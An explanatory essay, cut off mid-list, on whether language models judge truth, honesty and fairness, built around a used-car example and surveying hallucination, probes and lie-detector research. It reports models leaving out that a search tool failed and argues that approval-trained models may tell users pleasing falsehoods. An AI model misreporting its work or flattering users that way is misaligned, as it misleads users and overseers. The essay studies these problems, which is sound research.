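# Whether AI can judge truth, deception and right and wrong, and whether people judge any better

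## What it means to judge truth, honesty and right and wrong

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are AI systems that developers train first to predict text and then to answer questions, reason and use tools. People now ask these chatbots whether a claim is true, whether someone is honest, and what the right thing to do is. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether the systems judge such matters or only produce text that reads like a judgement, and about whether people, who also make many mistakes, judge any better.

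Suppose a woman has agreed to buy a used car and paid a deposit. The seller told her the car had never been in an accident. A friend then points out that the paint on one door does not match the rest. The buyer describes all this to a chatbot and asks whether the seller's claim is true, whether he is lying, and whether it would be fair to back out.

### What could show an answer wrong

The claim's truth depends on whether the car was in an accident, even if no evidence survives. An insurance record, a workshop invoice or a mechanic's inspection could show that the chatbot's answer is wrong. Researchers who test judges of any kind call the independently established correct answer the ground truth.

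Whether the seller is lying depends on what he believed and intended. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies by telling someone else something they believe to be false, intending that person to believe it. If a dealer hid the crash from the seller three years ago, the seller's statement is false but he is not lying, because he believes it. A lie can also turn out to be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and by bad luck the comrade is there.

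People can also deceive with statements they know to be true. A seller who knows that a previous owner wrecked the car might say "I've driven it for three years without a scratch". That is misleading, but it isn't a lie on the traditional definition. (Some philosophers reject that definition and count any statement made to deceive as a lie, while others require the statement to be false.) A mechanic's report could therefore show that the car was in a crash, but not whether the seller was honest. To judge his honesty, the buyer would need evidence of his state of mind, such as a repair bill in his name.

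Fairness is harder to define because people disagree about the standard itself. The law provides a written standard for part of the question, and it separates a buyer's right to back out of a deal from whether the seller lied. Fitzroy Legal Service's *The Law Handbook 2024* (2024) explains that under Australian common law, a person who honestly believed a false statement has not committed fraud, however unreasonable the belief. But the UK's *Misrepresentation Act 1967* preserves a buyer's right to undo some contracts without alleging fraud, even after both sides have carried out the deal.

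A legal right to cancel does not settle whether cancelling is morally right. Two people could agree on every fact about the car and about what the seller knew and intended, and still disagree. One might hold that a promise is binding unless the other side deceived you, while the other holds that the buyer promised to buy an undamaged car and this one is damaged. They cannot look up who is right in a register. Some answers are still worse than others, though. A moral answer can rest on a false factual premise, ignore the seller's losses, or contradict the answer the same judge gave last week in a case that differed only in the names. People with quite different moral views can recognise these faults.

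### How a language model arrives at an answer

The model receives the buyer's question as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) describes how the model then computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next, draws one, adds it to the row, and repeats these steps until the answer is complete.

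A model first learns these probabilities in pretraining. The developer runs it over an enormous body of text and compares each prediction with the token that came next. Anthropic lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and text from other models as training data for its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual token, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to lower the average penalty. The penalty measures how well the model predicts the text, whether or not the text is true.

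Post-training then changes which answers the model tends to produce. In one method, human raters compare answers and choose the better one, developers fit a scoring model to those choices, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well. The model picks up the raters' tastes as well as their knowledge. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that they prefer answers that agree with them. A buyer who writes "I'm sure he's lying" could therefore make the model more likely to agree.

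A different method replaces the rater with an automatic check. The model attempts a mathematics problem many times, a program awards 1 to each attempt with the right final answer and 0 to the rest, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This works only if some attempts succeed. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tried to train models to produce one exact film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably, after about 40 training steps without progress, but a smaller one that started at about 0.5% never learned. Partial credit for near misses can get around this problem, which comes from the all-or-nothing reward.

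Developers also use reinforcement learning, this same cycle of attempt, score and adjustment, to train models to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes. The extra steps can make the difference between a wrong answer and a right one. In 2025 the model DeepSeek-V3, which received the word DEEPSEEK as a few chunks of letters, was asked how many Ds it contains and answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

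No program can check in this way whether a seller is sincere or whether backing out is fair. For conduct and values, developers rely on raters and written principles. Anthropic trains its models to act in line with a document it calls a constitution. OpenAI trains its models on many examples of how its Model Spec, a public description of intended behaviour, applies to real situations.

The last step happens when the model is used. Training text stops at some date (30 April 2026 for the model that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page describes), and whatever the date, it is unlikely to include the repair history of one particular car. A model with a search tool can issue a query, and the software around it adds the results to the row of tokens, so the rest of the answer can draw on them. Without a search tool, the model can still produce a fluent paragraph about the car. OpenAI tests for this by giving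 models tasks that need search while the tool is broken, and counting how often the final message leaves out that the tool didn't work. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol left this out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The term describes only the output, whether or not the system believes anything, so a hallucination is not necessarily a lie. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They attribute such errors partly to pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has barely seen. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the researchers expect a model fresh from pretraining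 to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

They trace the rest to the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. They propose announcing a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is more than zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 90% likely to be right.

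### Counting errors

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. It is the figure people quote most, and it can hide a lot. Take 100 statements, 50 true and 50 false, and two judges who must call each one true or false:

| | Credulous judge | Suspicious judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True statements called true | 45 | 25 |
| True statements called false | 5 | 25 |
| False statements called false | 25 | 45 |
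| False statements called true | 25 | 5 |
| Correct out of 100 | 70 | 70 |

Both judges are 70% accurate, but the credulous one would accept half of all false claims, while the suspicious one would reject half of all true ones, including what many honest sellers say about their cars.

Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, splits such results into discrimination, which is how well a judge separates true from false, and bias, which is the judge's general leaning towards one answer. Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, give the standard formulas. If *H* is the share of true statements that the judge calls true, and *F* is the share of false statements that the judge calls true, then discrimination is *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*) and bias is *c* = −[z(*H*) + z(*F*)]/2.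 The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve (0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28). Both judges in the table have a *d′* of 1.28, but the credulous judge has a bias of −0.64, which is a truth bias, and the suspicious judge has a bias of +0.64.

In practice, too, one of the two quantities can change without the other. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled experiments in which 194,438 people rated the accuracy of news. People were markedly more sceptical of headlines that favoured the other political side, but this had no detectable effect on how well they told true news from false. *Beyond Belief* (2026) reports something similar for language models. With the small model LLaMA-3.1-8B, three kinds of added message, one of them unrelated, raised *c* by about 0.3 towards disbelief and barely changed discrimination. Other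 models responded differently, and a plain forewarning improved discrimination in one of them, Gemma-2-27B. A warning that makes a judge reject more falsehoods may therefore have improved the judge's discrimination or merely made the judge more suspicious, and finding out which requires testing the judge on true statements as well.

Accuracy also depends on the base rate, the share of cases that are of a given kind. If 90 of the 100 statements are true and both judges keep the same habits, the credulous judge gets 86 right and the suspicious judge gets 54. If only 10 are true, the scores swap. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the mix of cases behind it. This is a well-known problem in lie detection.

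Calibration is the match between how sure a judge claims to be and how often the judge is right. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Good calibration does not require good discrimination. Someone who answered "50% likely to be true" to every statement in the table would be perfectly calibrated but would not separate the true statements from the false ones. Training can also make calibration worse. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

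### Judging, being right and being worth acting on

Arguments about AI as a judge often treat three separate questions as one: whether the system judges at all, how often it is right, and whether anyone should act on its output.

Here, judging means deciding what is true or right by weighing evidence or reasons, not just producing an answer that happens to be correct. Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that language models don't do this. Even if they are right, that doesn't show how often the models make errors. A printed tide table is usually close to correct although it weighs no evidence, and juries sometimes convict innocent people after weighing evidence for weeks.

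Error rates don't show what goes on inside a model either. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which users had flagged mistakes. This comparison measures how often the answers are wrong on deliberately hard cases, and people can accept it whether or not they think the model judges.

Whether to act also depends on how much harm each kind of error would do, how easily the buyer can check, and what she would do otherwise. If the chatbot's answer is that the car has probably been in a crash, and such answers are right seven times in ten, she has good reason to pay for an inspection but not to report the seller to the police. She can rely on the answer to that extent without trusting the chatbot, if trust means expecting goodwill or responsibility from it. Even a very accurate system could be the wrong thing to act on where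 a person has to answer for the decision, as a magistrate does for a sentence.

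## The case that AI produces answers without judging them

Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that a language model never decides whether a statement is true. They accept that models often give correct and useful answers, but they object to how models produce them. Their objection would therefore stand even if models stopped making mistakes.

### A walk over word probabilities

They describe text generation as a walk on a mathematical graph, which is a set of points joined by lines. The points are tokens, the lines carry probabilities that the model learned from text, and an answer is the route of one walk. Suppose the car buyer's chatbot has written "The seller is probably". The next token might be "lying" with probability 0.4 or "mistaken" with probability 0.3, and other words share the rest. Developers can change how the software picks among them, but no such setting has anything to do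 with what happened to the car. A lower "temperature", for example, makes the most likely tokens even more likely.

Those who make this case conclude that nothing inside the system separates true continuations from false ones, because it draws both from the same probabilities. It gives a true answer when the likely words happen to match the facts, or when something outside the model, such as a document from a search, constrains the answer. On this view, the model does the same thing when it hallucinates as when it is right, so a hallucination is not a malfunction. A larger model better estimates what people would write, but it still has no test of whether it is true. A model may also repeat the same answer to a familiar question because its training text contains that answer many times, and they warn against taking this consistency for belief.

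### Seven differences from human judgement

Quattrociocchi and colleagues then divide human judgement into seven stages and argue that the models have only a superficial counterpart to each. They call the gaps grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causality, metacognition and value.

Grounding and parsing concern what a judge starts from. People start from sights, sounds and a social setting. A buyer who heard the seller hesitate over the word "accident" has evidence that might be missing from a typed account. The paper's example is the threat "say that again and see what happens", which a model might read in a transcript as a neutral remark. People also parse a scene into objects, people and intentions, whereas a model's software splits text into tokens, and a bad split can turn "therapist" into "the rapist". Both gaps are narrower than they look, because a person reading the transcript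 doesn't hear the tone of voice either, and DeepSeek-R1 got round its tokens by spelling the word out.

Experience here means what a judge already knows and how they came to know it. A mechanic remembers particular doors that he has resprayed, and he has known since infancy that solid objects don't pass through each other. A model instead has associations between words, so on this view it is likely to accept impossible events that are common in writing, such as people walking through walls in fiction.

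The causality gap is similar. Mismatched paint and crashes often appear together in text, so a model might infer a crash from the paint alone. A person can consider other reasons one door might be a different colour, such as a repair after a break-in. The authors cite experiments in which models did much worse on unfamiliar or hypothetical causal relationships. This is good evidence that those models relied on familiar patterns, but weaker evidence that they had no causal understanding at all, since people also reason worse about unfamiliar material.

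Metacognition means keeping track of one's own uncertainty. A person can notice that she doesn't know and decline to answer. According to the paper, a model has no such monitor, and its "I'm not sure" doesn't reflect any inner signal. This is the least convincing of the seven. After pretraining, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, which would be hard to explain if nothing in the model varied with its chances of being correct. A model does have to produce some token, but it can still decline to answer by producing "I don't know".

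Motivation and value concern what a judge wants and stands to lose. Training on human ratings can make a model behave as if it had preferences, but the authors say that this only shifts probabilities, sometimes oddly. They cite models that rejected harassing a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse but accepted torturing a woman for the same purpose. A person's verdict also commits him to something. If he wrongly tells the buyer that the seller lied, he may lose a friend or face a lawsuit, whereas a model loses nothing by being wrong or contradicting itself later.

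They call the result epistemia, a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation and the user feels she knows something that nobody has judged. A search engine gives her a page of links and leaves her to decide which to believe, while a chatbot gives her one finished paragraph. Epistemia differs from automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too much, because that term leaves open whether the system might deserve the trust. They deny that a language model could, since on their account it has no beliefs that could be right or wrong.

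Because epistemia can arise even when every answer is correct, accuracy scores can't refute the theory. The paper instead proposes testing how a model reaches its answers, by checking whether it holds back when evidence is missing, whether its conclusion changes when someone changes the cause, and whether that conclusion survives when a familiar correlation breaks down. These tests are sensible, but a model could pass them, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model's architecture rules out judgement.

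### How models and people rated news outlets

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo, Quattrociocchi and colleagues (2025) looked for epistemia in ratings of news websites. They gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 English-language outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable, without defining "reliable". They compared the answers with ratings by NewsGuard, whose staff assess outlets' editorial standards, transparency and factual accuracy. NewsGuard rated 1,188 of the outlets reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

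The models' ratings matched NewsGuard's for 85 to 97% of the unreliable outlets, depending on the model. They did worse on the reliable ones, of which GPT-4o mini called 32% unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. A second organisation, Media Bias/Fact Check, had scored 916 of the same outlets for credibility. The models were often more than 90% accurate on those with high or low scores, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about three quarters of the medium ones unreliable. So these models could tell good outlets from bad quite well, but some of them tended to rate outlets too harshly.

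The models also wrongly called reliable right-leaning outlets unreliable more often than reliable centre or left-leaning ones. The researchers think this is probably because extreme rhetoric and misinformation appear together in the training text, so the models associate respectable right-leaning journalism with both. They don't attribute it to partisanship.

To find out what the models were relying on, the researchers asked them for keywords. The words that models picked out as decisive on unreliable outlets' homepages included "trump", "biden" and "deep state". For reliable outlets, some models picked out "local news". The words that summarised each homepage overlapped much more between the two kinds of outlet, which suggests that they cover similar subjects in different ways. The researchers also gave models only an outlet's web address. They scored the models on F1, a measure from 0 to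 1 that falls when a judge misses cases or raises false alarms. Gemini 1.5 Flash still scored 0.78 with only the address, compared with 0.86 with the homepage. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 without the homepage and 0.79 with it.

The study then compared AI with people. Fifty Italian speakers with no training in assessing sources each chose and ranked five of six criteria. They then each looked at six Italian-language news sites, read up to two articles on each, and decided whether the site was reliable. Software built on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps. One part chose and ranked the criteria, others fetched the pages, five more scored one criterion each, and a last one gave the verdict. Because some sites blocked the software, the comparison covers only 27 outlets.

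The people did no better than guessing by NewsGuard's standard, since they called reliable and unreliable outlets reliable about equally often. The software caught every unreliable outlet, but it also rejected many reliable ones, and it rated as unreliable 77% of the outlets that people had accepted. A judge who rejected nearly everything would also catch every unreliable outlet, so the software's perfect score on those outlets is little evidence that it judges well.

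The model and the people both ranked factual accuracy as the most important criterion. After that, the model favoured disclosure of ownership, which professional fact-checkers also look at, while people gave more weight to emotional language and professional writing. If either was judging by the surface of the text, it was the people. Yet Loru and colleagues explain the same first choice in two ways, suggesting that people were probably reasoning about content while the model was drawing on word associations. The experiment didn't test either explanation.

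The study's evidence that models rely on word associations is suggestive at best. The keywords come from a model's own account of its verdict, which can omit whatever actually drove it. The test with web addresses shows that models know many outlets by reputation, but so does an experienced editor, who could call Reuters reliable without opening its homepage. Both would be relying on memory rather than evaluating the outlet afresh, which is different from reacting to the word "trump". The political pattern is the best evidence of the three, though other differences between the outlets could contribute to it. A more direct test would replace politically charged words on a page with neutral ones, leave its sourcing and corrections unchanged, and see whether the verdict changed. The models in the study also date from 2024 and early 2025, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current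 models.

### Reckoning, form and indifference to truth

Philosophers and linguists made similar arguments before most people had used a chatbot. Brian Cantwell Smith, in *Reckoning and Judgment*, separated two kinds of intelligence. Reckoning is the calculation computers excel at, and he included deep learning, the technology behind language models. Judgement, according to the University of Toronto's summary of his book, is deliberation that rests on ethical commitment and responsible action. A reckoning system might estimate from a photograph how likely it is that someone resprayed a car door. On Smith's account, even a good estimate would not be a judgement unless the system was also committed to getting the actual car right, and more computing power would improve the estimate but not create that commitment.

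A test could detect the commitment in Smith's distinction only if it shows in how a system behaves, for example when the system refuses to give a convenient answer because the evidence is against it. Whether a machine has it would then be an empirical question.

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on forms can't learn meaning from them. A form is a string of marks or sounds, and they define meaning as the relation between a form and what someone intends to communicate by it. The system can't learn this relation because it never encounters the intentions.

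They illustrate this with a thought experiment, which *The Octopus Test for Large Language Model AIs* retells. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and communicate by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the undersea cable, learns the patterns of their conversation and eventually starts replying in place of one of them. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander meets an angry bear, grabs some sticks and asks how to defend herself, the octopus cannot give useful advice because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

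A current chatbot could probably explain how to fend off the bear with sticks, because people have written a great deal about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller could answer that it is still rearranging forms. But their argument is narrower than people often suppose, because it concerns systems trained only to predict strings. Developers now also train chatbots on human ratings and on tasks with correct answers. It would take a further argument to show that this extra training supplies none of what was missing.

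Other critics say that ChatGPT's output, even when correct, is "bullshit" in the technical sense that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the word in a 1986 essay. Unlike a liar, who pays attention to the truth in order to hide it, a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. An example is a student who wants to sound as if he has done the reading. The critics argue that if the model has no intentions, it doesn't intend to tell the truth, and if it has some, its design suggests that it intends to sound convincing. They call this soft bullshit, as distinct from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is trying to do.

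Having no intention to tell the truth doesn't by itself make something a bullshitter, since a rock has none either. The critics answer that rocks don't produce sentences that look like statements of fact. The best reply is to grant this and define indifference to truth for a machine without a mind. On the proposed definition, a system bullshits when it answers a factual question without having assessed whether the answer is true. A model that only predicts the next word does this. The same model might stop if the software around it checked the answer against outside sources or handed the arithmetic to a calculator. The sources needn't be good, since a person who repeats an unreliable newspaper's claims in good faith is mistaken but isn't bullshitting.

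In October 2023 ChatGPT answered a question about the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond with five paragraphs of invented detail. Given the same prompt in November, it replied that there was no widely known incident of the kind. The change suggests that the behaviour isn't fixed, although the two answers don't show what caused it, and new training could have produced the second one without any check. If a model searches for information and the results decide which answer the user gets, the system is no longer indifferent to those results, even though, as a critic could object, it writes its queries and reads the results by the same word-by-word process.

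### Having nothing at stake

The moral version of the case is that a language model can state a moral view but does not hold one. Someone who thinks the buyer should keep her promise will usually feel bound by his own promises, even when keeping them leaves him worse off, and will accept blame if he breaks them. He also knows how it feels to be let down. A language model can write "You should keep your promise", but, the argument goes, it has never suffered harm, it risks nothing and nobody can sensibly blame it.

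The argument requires a magistrate to have something at stake only in the sense that she must answer for her ruling, to a higher court and to her own conscience. People usually want a judge to have nothing at stake in the case itself, so a magistrate who was the seller's cousin should not hear it.

The point about harm is harder to assess. A man who has never been cheated can still learn from victims why fraud is wrong, and a model's training text contains more testimony from victims than any person could read. But the man has been hurt in other ways, and a defender of the argument can say that he understands the victims only because of this. People also disagree about whether an AI system could have experiences at all.

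The argument is strongest on blame. A court can order a company to pay damages and a regulator can bar a doctor from practising, but it is difficult to say what would count as holding a chatbot responsible. Its developer can retrain it or switch it off, and neither looks much like the chatbot accepting blame. This is a reason for a person to remain responsible for a moral decision, but not a reason to expect worse advice from the chatbot, because someone with no responsibility for a decision can still see what is wrong with it.

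### Training for approval

Another version of the case is about training. When a model's training score comes from people's approval, it learns to produce answers people approve of, and some of those are false or wrong. This argument requires no theory of meaning and little detail about how models work inside.

Training can greatly amplify the raters' mistakes. Suppose raters compare a hedged, correct answer with a confident, wrong one and, because they can't check the facts, prefer the wrong one 60% of the time. The usual kind of scoring model turns this preference into a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.4 points, in favour of the wrong answer. Training then pushes the language model towards higher scores, while a penalty with weight β limits how far it moves from its earlier behaviour. If training reached its optimum, it would multiply the odds of the wrong answer against the right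 one by (0.6/0.4)^(1/β). With β = 0.1, that factor is about 58, so a model that initially gave both answers equally often would end up giving the wrong one about 98% of the time. Real training usually stops short of this optimum but moves towards it.

The same reasoning would apply to a student whose teacher marks essays on style, so it depends little on architecture. It also leads to a more specific prediction than the argument from word probabilities: approval should influence answers least where a program can check them, and most on questions such as whether the seller is sincere or whether backing out is fair.

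The argument from approval can hold even if a model represents true and false statements differently. A model could have an accurate picture of the facts and depart from it whenever the raters would prefer something else. Keeping track of both what is true and what the raters can detect may even make it easier for a model to win approval for false answers. Anyone who accepts the argument therefore has some reason to doubt that models are entirely unable to tell true from false.

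### Whether predicting text rules out judgement

An essay in Scientific American argues that a model can't know when it is hallucinating "because it cannot represent truth in the first place". Much of the case against AI judgement depends on the claim that models can't represent truth, but the facts about text prediction don't establish it.

Describing a language model as a walk on a graph leaves out how the model calculates the probability of the next token. That probability depends on the whole text so far, so each point on the graph would have to be an entire text rather than a single word. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible texts of a thousand tokens. No model could store a probability for each of them, so it has to calculate the probabilities from the preceding text. If judging happens anywhere in the system, it would happen in that calculation. A person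 dictating a letter could also be described as moving from word to word with certain probabilities, but that description wouldn't tell us whether she believed what she was dictating.

The training goal doesn't settle the question either. A program trained to predict the next entry in old tide tables might memorise them, or it might learn to compute something equivalent to the positions of the moon and the sun, which would also let it predict next year's tides. The goal is the same in both cases. Training a model to predict text likewise rewards anything that improves its predictions, and keeping track of what is true, or of what people wrongly believe, could help with a great deal of writing. Whether a model does either depends on its internal workings, and researchers have found states inside some models that vary with whether a statement is true.

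The premise that models encounter only text is also weaker than it was. When a developer rewards only correct solutions, the training signal depends on correctness as well as on what people tend to write. When a model runs a program and gets an error message, or searches for the car's registration and finds an insurance claim, it gets outside evidence for or against what it was about to say. Quattrociocchi and colleagues regard such tools as partial remedies that may reduce errors without producing belief or accountability. They are right about accountability, because a search tool doesn't make anyone answerable for the result. But their claim about belief needs further argument, because part of what they say distinguishes human judgement is that people's mistakes meet resistance from the world, and with these tools a model's mistakes do too.

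How far evidence can correct a model depends on the question. A model with access to the right records could detect an error in its answer about the crash. An error about the seller's sincerity would be harder to detect, and no record could correct the model on whether backing out was fair.

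## The case that AI models do track truth and moral reasons

Defenders of AI judgement look at how a system handles evidence, whatever it is made of. In their view, a system judges whether a claim is true if some of its internal states vary with the claim's truth, those states guide its answers, and new evidence can correct them. Suppose a chatbot answers that a car seller who denies a crash is probably telling the truth, then reads a repair invoice and changes its answer. It would meet this standard if the invoice changed an internal state representing whether the car had crashed, and that state changed the answer.

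### Whether a language model can have beliefs

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) start from the everyday observation that ChatGPT understands and correctly answers questions such as what the capital of France is. They argue that anything that reliably answers questions about a subject knows things about it, and that knowing something requires believing it. They add that answering is an action, and that actions involve intentions and goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, on a par with humans.

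A critic will reply that the first step assumes what is in dispute. Cappelen and Dever answer that people recognise understanding in each other without first settling on a theory of it, and that billions of exchanges with ChatGPT are better evidence than anyone's reaction to a thought experiment about an octopus. This answer is the weakest part of their case, because people readily see minds where there are none. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) accepts that people's judgements about chatbots reflect anthropomorphic assumptions. If all users share that tendency, the judgements of a billion users are hardly better evidence than those of a hundred.

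Cappelen and Dever's replies to particular objections are stronger. Describing ChatGPT as a text predictor doesn't show that it is nothing more, just as describing a hundred-dollar bill as dyed cotton and linen doesn't show that it isn't worth a hundred dollars. The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment has never seen the things the islanders talk about, but people today can talk about Plato without having seen him, because a long chain of speakers and texts connects them to him. Cappelen and Dever argue that training text connects a model to the world in the same way.

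They also argue that ChatGPT aims at truth. A heart's purpose is to pump blood because natural selection kept the hearts that pumped it well. Training similarly keeps the settings that predict text well, and most of that text was written by people trying to say true things. But pretraining also rewards predicting people's mistakes, so by the same reasoning the model's aim would be to match what people write. The argument works better for training that rewards only correct solutions.

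In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) instead take five conditions for mental representation from existing philosophical theories and check whether language models meet them. Internal states must carry information about the world, cause the system's behaviour, combine in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and result from some process of selection.

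Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Separate programs could read the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text, and work out whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. But the activations might have held only a record of the moves, from which the programs reconstructed the board themselves. So the researchers edited the activations that seemed to represent particular squares, and the model's predicted moves changed to match the edited board. This is good evidence that the model used the board position to choose its predictions.

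Conditions like these may be so easy to meet that too many things count as having beliefs. A Roomba robot vacuum cleaner also has internal states that carry information about a room and affect where it goes. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that a Roomba may meet some of the conditions to some degree, but reply that language models meet them to a higher degree. The difference matters for judgement because a Roomba that has detected a wall can use that information only to turn round, while a chatbot that has read about the wall can advise on where to put a sofa and change its advice when the owner mentions that the wall is coming down.

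*AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that, on a wide range of accounts of belief and desire, language agents (systems that use a language model to plan and act) can have both. Someone who finds this absurd could treat it as a reason to make those accounts stricter. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace such disputes to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are, so more evidence about the models may not be enough to settle them.

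The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that nothing has a belief unless it can change that belief in response to strong evidence. A model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends, so it seems to fail this test. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can still learn within a conversation. Cappelen and Dever give an example in which a user tells ChatGPT about a bag of 1,000 marbles, 999 large and red and one small and blue. ChatGPT put the probability of drawing a red marble at 99.9%. When the user added that the drawn marble was small, ChatGPT lowered the probability to zero.

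Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that models have beliefs in the fullest sense. Most theories tie such beliefs to acting on goals. Coding agents that plan and carry out long tasks seem to act on goals, but a slight change in the wording of a question can make a model behave quite differently. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. One possible reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe. The second reply would preserve the claim that models have beliefs, but it would also mean that a model might tell the car buyer something it doesn't believe.

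### How a truth probe works

A truth probe is a small separate program used to predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, ran simple sentences labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France", through several small models. One was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which processes text in 32 successive layers. At each layer, they recorded the 4,096 activations at the final full stop, where the model can draw on the whole sentence, and subtracted the average over the training sentences.

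They then fitted a linear classifier, which multiplies each activation by a weight, sums the products to get a score *s*, and converts the score into a probability that the sentence is true, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). A score of 2 becomes 0.88 and a score of −2 becomes 0.12. Fitting adjusts the weights until true training sentences get high probabilities and false ones get low probabilities, without changing the language model. Researchers call these weights a truth direction because they define a direction in the space of possible activations.

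The important step is testing the probe on sentences it was not trained on. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect probe gives 1, and a probe that gets every pair backwards gives 0.

From the fourth layer on, Poulis and colleagues' probes were almost perfect on new sentences about cities. But on negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes had an AUC close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, as they would if they reflected only whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the word "not". In the middle layers, probes fitted only to sentences without negation also worked well on negated ones, so the model seems to compute partway through its layers whether the whole sentence is true.

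Researchers have disagreed about whether probes detect truth. In 2023 Burns and colleagues found truth directions without using labels, and in 2024 Marks and Tegmark reported directions that worked across topics and sentence structures. But Levinstein and Herrmann found that some earlier probes failed on negated sentences, which suggested that those probes had never found truth. The layer results offer one explanation for that failure. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent truth directions only in more capable models, and offers another explanation, that success depends more on the language model than on the probe.

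The probes worked mainly on facts a model could recall. They generalised much less well when the model had to count how many cities in a group were in a given country, or do arithmetic with intermediate results.

### What else a probe could be detecting

Levinstein and Herrmann also raised a deeper objection, which applies even if a probe succeeds on negated sentences. The probe may detect something that merely correlates with truth in the training sentences, such as what people commonly say. "Paris is in France" is both true and commonly said. To distinguish truth from what is commonly said, researchers could fit a probe to ordinary facts and then test it on popular misconceptions, which are commonly said but false.

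Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, ran much of this test on 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They paired correct answers with incorrect ones from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. On held-out questions, their probes distinguished the two with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.97. Familiarity alone can't easily explain this result, because the incorrect answers are ones that people often give.

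However, those probes had trained on other TruthfulQA questions, so they may have learned what the right answer to a trick question tends to look like. When the researchers fitted a probe to one question set and tested it on another, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.66, which is close to guessing. Fitting a probe to several sets together raised the AUC to between 0.73 and 0.91 in models of at least a billion parameters trained to follow instructions. A probe seems to need varied examples to find anything general. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues, more sceptically, that models' representations of truthfulness depend on superficial resemblance.

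Familiarity isn't the only possible impostor. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three tests in which truth goes against something else:

- **Likelihood.** The text before the question contains wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so a wrong answer becomes the more likely continuation.
- **A character's belief.** The model plays someone who privately believes a falsehood, for example that 7 × 6 = 13, but has no instruction to say so.
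- **Obedience.** The model must give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The researchers compare "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

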